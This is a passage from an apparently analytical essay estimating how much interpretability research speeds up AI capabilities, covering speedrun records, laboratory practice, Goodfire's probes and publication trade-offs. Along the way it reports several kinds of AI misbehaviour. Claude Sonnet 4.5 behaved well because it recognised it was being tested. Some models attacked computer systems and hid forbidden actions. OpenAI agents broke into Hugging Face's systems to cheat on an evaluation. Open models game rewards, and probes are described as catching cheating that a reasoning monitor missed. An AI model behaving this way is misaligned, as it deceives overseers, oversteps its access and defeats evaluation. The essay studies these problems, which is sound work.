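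A month later Dial reported two more savings in *New Record* (2026). Another submission had accidentally applied the offset to the wrong entries, and correcting this saved 0.5 seconds. Adding a table of learned vectors for pairs of neighbouring tokens saved 5.1 seconds. Like the smear module, the table provides information about the previous token, but the model looks up the pair directly.

Brunborg took lookup much further. His program uses the computer's otherwise idle general-purpose processors to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in the training data. It gives the most common continuations to the model as hints, and the model learns how much weight to give them. The table draws on 37 billion tokens, far more than the model itself trains on. For some passages that appear only a few times in those tokens, including some from well-known books, the hints cut the prediction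 error from 3.4–4.6 to 0.03–0.19, though most of the overall gain comes from ordinary short phrases. Brunborg started from a fact about data, that text repeats itself, and a fact about model behaviour, that language models learn little from passages they have seen only a few times. His method saved 33 seconds, more than Dial's 16 changes combined, and cut the running time by 83%.

### What the seconds can't measure

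The estimated gain from any one change depends on which changes came before it. The smear module, the key offset and the table of token pairs all supply information about the previous token, so whichever was added first probably got credit for some of the gain the others could have produced. Re-timing the final program with one change removed at a time would give different numbers, which might not add up to the total gain.

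The choice of a three-month period also matters. Jordan and colleagues say that a 2024 paper by Zhanchao Zhou and colleagues inspired another component, extra embeddings mixed into the values in attention. That paper's title presents its method as a way to relieve "attention concentration", which is closely related to the attention sink. The record that introduced these embeddings, in December 2024, cut the time from 4.66 to 4.41 minutes. This 15-second saving was about 5% of the running time, a larger proportion than the smear module and gate saved together. Starting the count a year earlier might therefore show more influence from interpretability, but it would also add that period's much larger gains to the total.

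A list of records also leaves out the ideas that failed. The team that set a 2026 record, which Brunborg lists as "Learnable XSA", also tried adding an explicit attention sink and register tokens, both rooted in interpretability findings. Neither produced a faster run. The opening marker apparently already served as a sink. Without knowing how many such attempts there were, nobody can say whether interpretability is a better source of ideas than guesswork.

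The entrants are also mostly volunteers, who may get their ideas from different sources than engineers at large companies do. In 2025 larry-dial wrote that he had been looking at language models for six months in his spare time, and called his improvements "pretty surface level". He expected the leading laboratories to be well ahead. Those laboratories may have found the same improvements long before, or had no use for them.

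Finally, a change that helps a model with 124 million parameters may do nothing for one a thousand times larger. Jordan and colleagues agree that some of the contest's methods are unlikely to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. They used the October 2024 program to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which matched GPT-2 of that size on a test of common-sense reasoning for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. But that program predates all 16 changes, so the result doesn't show whether they scale. The smear module and the gate are more likely to scale than most of the other changes, because methods closely related to each have improved models with billions of parameters.

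The contest's best-known contribution to large models is Muon, the optimizer that Moonshot and DeepSeek adopted. Jordan and Bernstein introduced it in October 2024, when it helped cut the record time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Jordan and colleagues write that many of its details came from experiments in an earlier contest to train image classifiers quickly, and that its central calculation came from theoretical work on optimizers. They mention no finding about what a trained network computes.

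## What practitioners and laboratories report

Unlike speedrun entrants, people who train models for release rarely explain each change they make. The best exceptions are open projects, whose engineers also write about what went wrong. The large laboratories have recently explained what their interpretability teams do.

### How a training team accepts a change

In *The Smol Training Playbook*, Ben Allal, Tunstall and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face describe how they built SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens. They started with an architecture that already worked and changed one thing at a time. To test each change, they trained the model with and without it on about 100 billion tokens, then compared prediction error and some benchmark scores. They accepted a change if it improved performance, or if it had another benefit, such as lower memory use, and did little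 harm. Testing and debugging took about 161,000 hours of chip time, compared with 276,000 for the main training run.

A change can pass this test without anyone knowing why it helps, as with SwiGLU. Hugging Face's engineers accepted grouped-query attention because it matched ordinary attention while storing fewer keys and values. They also have reasons to distrust plausible arguments. For example, they warn that training on text from scientific papers can make small models worse, even though it looks like ideal training data.

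Interpretability can still supply the idea for a test. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 omits rotary position embeddings from every fourth layer, an arrangement its engineers took from *Rope to Nope and Back Again* (2025) by Bowen Yang and colleagues at the company Cohere. Yang and colleagues had looked at where attention goes when a model must find one fact in a long text. In a model that mixed layers with and without position embeddings, the layers without them attended to the fact, while the others mostly attended to recent tokens. This finding seems to have mattered most for a further step, giving the layers with position embeddings a short attention window. Hugging Face adopted the mixture of layers but not the short windows. It said it adopted the mixture to improve performance on long texts, and its own tests supported this.

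Engineers also look more closely at a network when training goes wrong, although often they don't need to. About a trillion tokens into training SmolLM3, Hugging Face's team noticed that it was doing worse than an older 1.7-billion-parameter model had at the same stage. By ruling out other causes, they found that chips holding different slices of the model had all started with the same random numbers. They fixed the bug and restarted training without studying what the network had learned.

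Engineers at Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes its models' data and code, came closer to studying internals when they built OLMo 2, released in November 2024. They linked some sudden jumps in prediction error to documents with long repeated sequences, and measured how signals grew or shrank from layer to layer. They then changed the network's starting weights. They also stopped using a training rule that steadily shrinks the token vectors, because small vectors led to large adjustments in the early layers. Hugging Face copied this second change. As in DeepSeek's work on outliers, the engineers tracked the size of the numbers rather than what they represented.

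### What laboratories use interpretability teams for

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explained that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely because it was disappointed by the progress it and others had made. Team members now choose problems they think matter for the safe development of advanced AI, try the simplest methods first, and check their progress with "proxy tasks", which are concrete tests on today's models.

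Their main example is work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Lindsey's team computed a steering vector for the concept of being tested. A steering vector is a list of numbers that shifts a model's activations towards or away from a concept. When the team subtracted this one, misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the DeepMind team published its post, Neel Nanda named this case as one that had influenced his thinking. The work helped Anthropic evaluate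 a model it had already trained, so it is not an example of better model engineering.

DeepMind's researchers are most critical of their own work on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large set, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. The team spent much of 2024 on them, partly on designs that reproduced the activations more accurately with the same number of active features. But nobody could say what a given level of reconstruction error implied for anything else. The researchers had predicted that classifiers built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget things. They did help people discover things they hadn't thought to look for, such as a model's internal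 record of which people and places it can recall facts about, but the team gave them lower priority.

This account is fairly credible because researchers have little reason to exaggerate the failure of a method they spent a year on. But they were making the case for a new approach, which looks better if the old one did badly. The tests also concerned safety and understanding, so the disappointing results don't show that the tools would be useless for designing a better model.

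One remark from Google DeepMind's team directly concerns architecture. The team sees some progress in building models to be easy to interpret from the start, but no sign that this will become cheap enough for the most capable models. Adopting such a design would presumably make those models more expensive, the opposite of what people worried about spillover have in mind.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 3, 2026) wrote that the team had moved from a long-term attempt to understand networks fully to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models write down less of their thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss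 more. Another reason is the need to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Anthropic says its interpretability methods, including one that trains Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary text, make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning.

Lindsey also wants interpretability to help predict how training will affect a model's alignment. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, so efforts to shape Claude's character may change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If researchers could tell in advance, by looking inside a model, which training would generalise, that would influence which training method they chose. The aim would be to improve the model's behaviour, though a company could use the same knowledge to make other kinds of training more effective.

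Safety researchers may prefer to report safety uses, particularly if they think advancing capabilities is harmful. They may also not know how other teams use their results. If an engineer at Anthropic or DeepMind got an idea for a more efficient attention layer from an internal talk, neither statement would include it. Still, a team that spent much of its time improving architectures would have trouble describing its priorities this way, so the statements are decent evidence that neither company uses its interpretability team mainly for architecture or efficiency. They also fit the survey of 138 researchers, who rated interpretability least important for engineering.

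### Finding out what preference data teaches

Interpretability has a clearer role in post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In one common form, preference training, a model learns from pairs of responses in which one is labeled as better. The labels don't record why, so if the better responses are also more flattering, the model may learn to flatter.

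Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a paper from Goodfire, try to detect such side effects before training and prevent them. They start from a standard result. If training maximises a reward and penalises departures from the original model, the ideal outcome is

probability of a response after training ∝ probability before × exp(reward ÷ β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and β is 1. If the reward for one is higher by 1, it becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Bhalla and colleagues then treat the reward as a sum of scores for separate concepts. If 0.6 of that advantage comes from flattery and 0.4 from usefulness, the remedy is to take the flattery out:

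corrected reward = reward − λ × score for the unwanted concept

When λ is 1, the response becomes only about 1.5 times as likely. The separation assumes the concepts are statistically independent, which they often won't be. Politeness and flattery, for instance, probably tend to occur together, so penalising one may reduce the other.

Subtracting from the reward is one of four methods that they compare:

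| Method | What it does during training | Does it need the model's internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Subtracts a score for the unwanted trait | Yes, if the score comes from activations |
| Activation steering | Pushes the activations towards the trait | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting | Asks for the trait in the prompt | No |
| Data filtering | Removes examples or tokens that show the trait | Not necessarily |

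Pushing a model towards flattery during training is meant to keep it from learning to flatter. If a temporary vector or instruction already makes the flattering response likely, training doesn't have to change the model's weights as much to produce it. When the engineer then removes the vector or instruction, the flattery should mostly disappear.

To test the methods, Bhalla and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B five traits, including overconfidence and avoidance of conflict. They rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts in an initial training stage and to 5% of those in preference training, which was enough to produce every trait. All four methods substantially reduced the traits compared with training on the altered data without any remedy, although filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits.

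Inoculation prompting was among the more reliable methods, and it requires no access to a model's internals. Correcting a reward isn't specific to interpretability either, since Bhalla and colleagues compare their version to an earlier method for stopping models from writing longer and longer responses. Interpretability therefore seems to contribute more to finding the problem than to fixing it. In the test, the researchers knew which traits to look for because they had put them there. With ordinary data, they use a sparse autoencoder to find features that are significantly more common in either the preferred or the rejected responses, and show these to the person in charge of training. A simpler alternative would be to have a language model read the pairs of responses and list the differences. That would be the natural baseline under DeepMind's advice to start with the simplest method.

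The researchers applied this method to Dolci, the public preference dataset that Ai2 used for its Olmo 3 models. They found that preference training on Dolci made a model easier to talk into breaking its safety rules than before. According to Ai2 (2026), Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred response went along with a harmful request, sometimes one presented as fiction, and the rejected response discouraged it. The method also showed that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish, an effect that developers would be unlikely to test for.

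This satisfies much of what Orgad and colleagues ask of actionable research, because people looked inside a model, found a specific fault in the data, and tested targeted changes to correct it. But Goodfire ran the experiments, and Ai2 doesn't report changing Dolci or retraining a released model because of them. Ai2 also gives no figures for how much the changes helped, and it has a reason to publicise the work, which it presents as an argument for fully open models like its own.

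### Measured improvements in training

A few other studies report how much interpretability tools changed the result of training. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), Helena Casademunt and colleagues addressed a side effect of narrow training in which a model that learns to write insecure code also starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They identified directions in the model's activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts and removed them during training. This cut misaligned answers by a factor of ten compared with ordinary training on the same data, without harming performance on the training task.

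In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Aaditya Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire based the training reward on a model's internals. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect claims that Google's Gemma 3 12B model had probably made up, and rewarded the model for correcting or withdrawing them. The trained model, with the probes running alongside it, was 58% less likely to make things up than the original, and its scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. The 58% figure is for the whole procedure compared with the untouched original, so it doesn't show how much better probes are than another way of grading the same claims.

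Of these results, Prasad's comes closest to a gain in capability, because a model that invents fewer facts is more useful for almost any job. Casademunt's improves a model's behavior without making it more capable. A third study used an interpretability tool to make models less capable on purpose. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford wanted to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used sparse autoencoders to label medical tokens, trained a classifier that takes little compute to run on those labels, and filtered the medical tokens out of the pretraining data. For their largest models, this reduced learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have.

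These are all research results, and none of the three papers changes a model's architecture or makes it cheaper to run. The companies that make the most widely used models could be using similar methods in post-training without saying so. Those methods would be easier to hide than a new attention layer, which anyone who downloads the weights can see.

### Goodfire and OpenAI

Goodfire, the company behind much of this work, is also trying to use interpretability during training. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) deals with reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward without doing what its developers wanted. In an extreme case in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for a way to cheat on an evaluation.

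Goodfire's researchers took simple pieces of code with and without cheating and computed the difference between a model's average activations on each:

direction = average activation with cheating − average activation without

They could then score new activity by how far it points in that direction, which takes much less compute than having a second language model read everything. They report that probes for this signal caught cases missed by a monitor that read the model's written reasoning, and that the probes generalized well beyond their training data.

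They also found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three leading open models, including Kimi K3, on three sets of tasks. Their examples include reasoning about hidden tests, recognising an evaluation and copying a remembered solution. Many people wouldn't call the first two cheating, so the figures shouldn't be read as rates of sabotage or fraud.

A probe like this could improve capabilities as well as safety. Models often learn to cheat because a training task is broken or impossible, and Goodfire suggests using the probes to find and repair such tasks. A model trained on the repaired tasks would learn fewer tricks and more of the skills the tasks are meant to teach. If that worked in a commercial training run, an interpretability tool would have directly improved model engineering, but Goodfire says it is still researching how to use the probes to reduce reward hacking.

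The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on how readable neurons are, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. The reported circumstances point to an interest in debugging and security. A price above $5 billion would suggest that OpenAI expected a lot from interpretability, though a buyer may also want a company for its staff or to keep it away from competitors. Anthropic is one of Goodfire's backers.

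On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Goodfire described a more practical role, in which its researchers would work inside OpenAI to monitor training runs and debug unwanted behaviour. The two roles are compatible but create different incentives. An evaluator should be willing to report that a monitoring system doesn't work, while a company that sells interpretability tools gains if its own system appears to work well. OpenAI's rules for the programme cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which suggests that it recognised this conflict.

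Goodfire's commercial ambitions are much broader than this arrangement. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with its chief executive, Eric Ho, predicts that interpretability will support everything from choosing training data to debugging and customising models, and will turn AI development from "witchcraft" into deliberate engineering. The Dolci work is a small example of choosing data and debugging. The prediction is a sales pitch and is weak evidence of what engineers do now.

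Goodfire's researchers could produce better evidence by working inside OpenAI, where they will see how a leading laboratory trains its models. It is unclear how much of that evidence will become public. The programme has rules for publication and responsible disclosure, so findings about safety may well be published. But if the researchers found a way to make the next model cheaper to train, OpenAI would have a commercial reason to keep it secret. Goodfire would also have little reason to publicise a finding that its tools were useless for training.

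## What the record implies for estimates of capability spillover

Most of the public argument about spillover from interpretability took place on AI safety forums in 2023, and H3 prompted some of it. With three more years of evidence, we can check some of the claims from that debate and attempt a rough estimate of the spillover.

### The positions in 2023

In April 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed how much mechanistic interpretability research people should publish. They thought such research could advance capabilities by improving a model directly, giving someone else the idea for a design, or helping engineers test changes faster. They knew of two papers whose authors had confirmed that induction heads were a core motivation. Otherwise, they thought very few gains had depended on work interpreting particular networks, because most advances came from broad insights combined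 with trial and error.

In a forum comment from the same year, a commenter, apparently Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, put the spillover at "pretty much zero" and challenged an opponent to name one substantial state-of-the-art advance that such research had decisively influenced. The opponent replied that Hyena would qualify if it delivered what its paper promised. In later tests, transformers still outperformed Hyena.

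Chan took a similar view of H3. He wrote that earlier designers had also credited interpretability, but that as far as he knew, none of their designs had contributed to state-of-the-art models or kept its advantage as models grew. He added that this was no reason to publish everything, since a single lasting success could have a very large effect.

Others thought the poor record was a weak guide to the future. Nate Soares, who supports interpretability research, argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) that the field was probably not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if it ever became good enough to make a real difference to safety, researchers would find serious capability improvements first. Lucius Bushnaq blamed the lack of capability gains on interpretability being "really bad" so far. He argued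 that people had found current architectures mostly by guesswork, and he saw little sign that these were near the limits of what the hardware and data allow.

Neel Nanda agreed that interpretability had done little for either capabilities or safety because researchers weren't yet good at it. But he wanted the field to grow, and thought worrying about every indirect effect would paralyse people. Stephen Casper pointed out that methods for making networks more interpretable often make them perform worse. He also doubted that mechanistic work was very relevant to engineers, and noted that training models on human feedback, which also came out of safety research, was already changing the world.

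### Chan's claim three years later

Chan's claim about state-of-the-art models was reasonable in 2023 but now needs correcting, because at least one interpretability finding has probably contributed to large released models. The discovery of attention sinks probably influenced the softmax bias in gpt-oss, MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4, and Xiaomi's tests showed a benefit from the bias.

Someone defending the claim could reply that the very best models are closed and nobody outside the companies knows whether they contain anything similar, but that would make the claim impossible to check without showing that it is true. A better defence is that none of the people who used findings about attention sinks in their designs gave safety as their purpose. The best example of a safety-motivated finding reaching released models is induction heads, which were only one of several influences on Mamba,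 whose layers appear in hybrids such as Nemotron-H.

The same distinction explains much of the gap between "pretty much zero" and the view of Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he writes that interpretability has already led to improvements in many clear cases. His examples include H3, register tokens, and a 2013 method that Zeiler and Fergus used to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. He also counts informal studies of outliers and attention sinks, and the work that led to better ways of representing a token's position.

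An estimate of zero is clearly too low under a definition that broad, but much of what he counts is engineers' research on their own models, which isn't spillover.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) makes a different complaint, that interpretability mostly explains phenomena people already discovered by other means. Several cases fit this description, including the usual explanation of why Alibaba's attention gate works. Attention sinks and previous-token heads are exceptions.

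### Whether better tools have changed the record

If interpretability has contributed little to capabilities because its tools are immature, its contributions should grow as the tools improve. The tools have improved a great deal since 2023, if Cammarata's figures for readable neurons are roughly right. There is little sign of a matching increase in contributions to architecture. The clearest recent example, Dial's partial key offset, used a finding from 2022 and improved a very small model.

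There is more evidence of spillover in post-training. Goodfire's work with probes and preference data is close to the third route that Hobbhahn and Chan described, in which interpretability tools help engineers with work they are already doing. Their prediction has therefore partly come true, but mostly in research prototypes.

That is only weak support, because the argument is very hard to refute. Whenever the tools contribute little, its supporters can say the tools still aren't good enough. Bushnaq himself guessed that proper alignment would require enough understanding to write a program about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any numerical optimisation. Nobody is close to that, and a record built with much weaker tools can't show what would happen if somebody reached that level.

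The argument also assumes that current architectures can be improved a lot. They probably can, given how quickly training has become more efficient. But engineers have found most of those efficiency gains without a detailed understanding of networks, so room for improvement doesn't by itself give interpretability an advantage over trial and error.

A commenter on Soares's post relayed an argument that interpretability might gain an advantage as models get larger, because trial and error gets more expensive and researchers may look elsewhere for ideas. So far, engineers have mostly limited this expense by testing changes on small models or in short training runs, as Hugging Face did for SmolLM3.

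### The contribution of a single finding

The size of a finding's contribution depends on how much the resulting design improves models, how many developers adopt it, how much of the credit belongs to the finding, and how much sooner the design arrived because of it. It helps to express the improvement as time. Suppose better algorithms multiply the efficiency of training by *r* each year, so that developers can reach the same capability with 1/*r* of the compute. A design that multiplies efficiency by *g* is then worth

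days of progress = 365 × ln *g* ÷ ln *r*

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula uses logarithms because successive improvements multiply. If efficiency grows sixfold in a year, it grows about 2.4-fold in the first half and 2.4-fold again in the second.

Take a design that makes training 2% more efficient. At sixfold yearly growth it is worth 365 × ln 1.02 ÷ ln 6, or about four days. In other words, a developer with the design is where it would otherwise have been four days later. The other factors reduce this:

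average lead = days of progress × *a* × *s* × *m* ÷ *H*

Here *a* is the share of AI development that uses the design, and *s* is the finding's share of the credit. *H* is the length in months of the period being considered, and *m* is the number of those months in which developers had the design only because of the finding. If half of AI development adopts the 2% design and the finding deserves half the credit, the four-day lead shrinks to one day. If engineers would have found the design a year later without the finding, the average lead over three years is eight hours.

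The 2% is hypothetical but plausible. Dial's smear module and attention gate together saved a little over 1% of a training run, which by the same formula comes to about two days before any discounts.

Mamba is a harder case because the possible gain is much larger. Nemotron-H runs up to three times as fast as comparable transformers on long inputs. A threefold saving in training compute would be worth 224 days, though treating the speedup as such a saving is far too generous. If a tenth of AI development used such layers and induction heads deserved a tenth of the credit, the gain would be about two days. Both fractions are guesses, and using a third for each would give 25 days. Engineers also had other ways to get similar savings, such as the linear attention in Kimi Linear, so *m* is probably small.

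The factor *m* is the most open to dispute. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls it dangerous to argue that an advance matters little if others would soon make it anyway. The objection has some force, because the formula assumes that the lead disappears completely once others would have found the design. If developers used those months to make further discoveries, part of the lead would last. A researcher can also easily convince herself that someone else is about to publish. But giving a finding permanent credit for a design that three other teams were close to would overstate spillover at least as badly as these errors understate it.

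### How fast algorithms improve

The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

*k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. Models in one generation of Meta's Llama share a training recipe, so *k* was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

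This figure is very uncertain, mainly because of *k*. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold yearly gain and the Llama 3.1 models a 20-fold one, and the full range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, they got a gain of about ninefold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates progress of 16× to 60× per year for models from 2023 to 2025. It compares this with about 3× per year in an earlier study by Ho and colleagues, which covered 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the higher result comes largely from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so almost any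 later model of similar capability looks like a great algorithmic advance.

The table gives the value of different gains, in days, at three of these rates, before any discounts for adoption, credit or timing.

| Gain in training efficiency | 3× a year | 6× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.6 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 32 | 19 | 8.5 |
| Twofold | 230 | 141 | 62 |
| Tenfold | 765 | 469 | 205 |

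A faster rate means each gain saves less time, because the field would have made the same progress sooner without it. For the 2% design, the choice of rate hardly matters, since the estimate is between two and seven days in every column. The guesses about credit and timing matter more.

These day counts cover algorithmic progress only. Developers also use more compute every year, by a factor of about 4.1 for notable models, according to an estimate cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Together with the sixfold algorithmic gain, that makes growth of about 25-fold a year, so the 2% design is worth just over two days of overall progress. The calculation also leaves out savings in running a finished model, which are the main benefit of Mamba and of short attention windows with a softmax bias. Estimating the effect of those savings would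 require a separate rate.

### From one finding to the whole field

Adding up the days for separate findings would overstate the total, because improvements overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several changes in one small model, efficiency rose 7.9-fold over an older design, compared with the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. On the formula's logarithmic scale, the combined gain was about a third smaller than expected.

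It may be better to start with all algorithmic progress and estimate interpretability's share of it. In the strict count for the NanoGPT speedrun, that share was 7%. The same share of a year's progress would be 26 days' worth, but the speedrun is a poor model for overall progress because its entrants were refining a transformer that already worked. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, again on a logarithmic scale, to two much larger changes. These were the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older recurrent architecture, and the compute-optimal scaling that Hoffmann and colleagues worked out in 2022.

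Neither change came from a finding about the inside of a trained network. If interpretability accounted for 7% of the remaining 12%, its share would be about 0.8%, or three days of progress a year. This calculation is fragile because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, their account ends in 2023, and the 7% comes from a contest among volunteers.

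In another forum exchange, a researcher who was apparently Paul Christiano, known for early work on training models with human feedback, independently made a guess of similar size. He expected that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored spillover completely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%, which is under four days a year. Both figures are rough, so their agreement is only weak evidence.

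The three days include findings by engineers who were studying their own models, and designs that others had reached without the relevant finding. Judging by the public record, safety-motivated interpretability has therefore more likely sped up progress by hours per year, or perhaps a day or two, than by weeks. This is closer to Hobbhahn and Chan's "very few gains" than to no gains.

### What could make the estimate wrong

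A single large success would greatly change the estimate, and the 88% figure suggests that algorithmic progress depends heavily on a few such successes. At sixfold yearly growth, a tenfold gain equals 469 days of progress, so even a 1% chance of one adds more on average than a certain 2% gain.

The lack of a large success so far is weaker evidence than it looks. If such successes occur at random, on average once every ten years, the chance of seeing none in five years is about 61%. A researcher who expected one per decade and another who expected none would both find the record unsurprising. Judgements about such rare events have to rest mostly on other evidence, such as the very small number of tenfold gains that AI research of any kind has produced.

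Small tests can underestimate or overestimate how much a design will help at scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at reaching one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. The benefit of a design inspired by interpretability could likewise grow with scale, or it could fade, as the benefits of Peng and colleagues' improved attention sinks did when they trained their models for longer.

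Secrecy probably makes estimates based on the public record too low, by an unknown amount. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes how much AI is speeding up research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. The assessment isn't about interpretability, but it confirms that Anthropic has research knowledge it considers valuable to competitors.

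Companies are becoming a little more open about their overall pace. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the record of how well Anthropic's base models predict text and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. Such a record can show how fast models improve, but not which ideas improved them. Secrecy also limits the damage, because a finding that only one laboratory uses has a small *a*.

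Errors in giving credit can make estimates of spillover too low or too high. Engineers may use findings they never cite, or they may cite a mechanism to make a lucky result look principled. Interpretability researchers have reasons to encourage the second error. Potts advises them to "book some more concrete wins" in improving models so that the field meets less scepticism. Safety researchers who fear spillover have the opposite incentive and may keep quiet about a useful result. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

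AI systems that do research could make past experience a poor guide. AP (2026) reported in November that, according to an independent analysis, Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If algorithms everywhere improved at twice the old pace (36-fold a year instead of sixfold), the 2% design would be worth two days of progress instead of four. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly report how much of their research AI performs, which would help outsiders choose a better rate.

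AI agents that do research could also change how often engineers use interpretability findings. A team of agents could read every interpretability paper and test each vague closing remark about better architectures, which few people have had the patience to do. More findings would then lead to designs, and sooner. But the same agents could compare thousands of variants without any theory, as the search behind Primer did in 2021, and reach many of the same designs that way. It is unclear which effect would be larger. The greater risk may be that agents make interpretability itself much better within a few months. The situation that Soares and Bushnaq warned about could then arrive before anyone had updated an estimate based on the old tools.

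### Whether to publish a particular result

A low average spillover is a poor basis for deciding whether to publish an unusual result. Hobbhahn and Chan expected a small number of publishing decisions to account for most of the effect. They warned that someone who has published five minor results without harm shouldn't conclude that a major one will be harmless too. Publication is also practically impossible to reverse.

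They therefore recommended judging each result separately and choosing its audience accordingly, from a few trusted colleagues to a major conference. They thought another example of a known kind of circuit carried very little risk, and that methods for detecting something inside a model were less risky than basic insights that could change architectures or training. The record supports most of this. Designers have used general facts about transformers, such as previous-token heads and attention sinks, but there is little sign that they have used descriptions of how a model performs one narrow task. However, detection methods may be riskier than they seemed in 2023, because researchers have since used probes to provide rewards during training.

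The benefit to safety has to go into the same calculation. The comment apparently by Christiano suggested valuing research as

safety progress − *X* × acceleration

where *X* is the harm done by a given amount of acceleration. Suppose that an extra year to prepare for advanced AI would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. Bringing advanced AI forward by four days would then raise that chance by about 1 in 9,000, and publishing would be worthwhile if the result reduced the chance by more than that. Someone who thought a year was worth ten percentage points would need a reduction ten times as large.

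Safety benefits need the same discounts as capability gains. A finding counts only if developers adopted it, it contributed to the benefit, and simpler methods were not about to achieve the same thing. One participant in the 2023 debate objected that people who dismissed spillover because interpretability had not produced capability gains overlooked how few alignment improvements it had produced. Potts, though enthusiastic about the field, wrote in 2025 that he still had no safety success story to point to. He noted that when GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people detected the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its instructions, without needing to look inside the model, as far as the public knew.

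Anthropic's use of a steering vector to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a better example of the field's benefits, since it revealed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed, but nobody has estimated how much it reduced any risk. The safety benefit and the capability spillover may therefore both be small, and the uncertainty about each may be larger than the difference between them.

People also disagree about how much spillover would be acceptable. A second commenter on Soares's post preferred a world in which capabilities were six months ahead but everyone could easily look inside their models. At sixfold yearly growth, six months of progress equals about 45 findings of 2% each, far more than the public record suggests interpretability has contributed. The commenter thought tools improve mainly because thousands of people use them and fix their faults, which secrecy would prevent. Soares accepted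 that secrecy slows research, but thought the field would eventually have to work in private. He favoured a network of researchers from different organisations who would share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

Such a promise matters most inside companies that build AI, because a company's own engineers may still be able to use a dangerous finding that it keeps private, while an academic who withholds one may keep it from every engineer who could use it. Casper advised that it may often be better not to do work that is too risky to publish.
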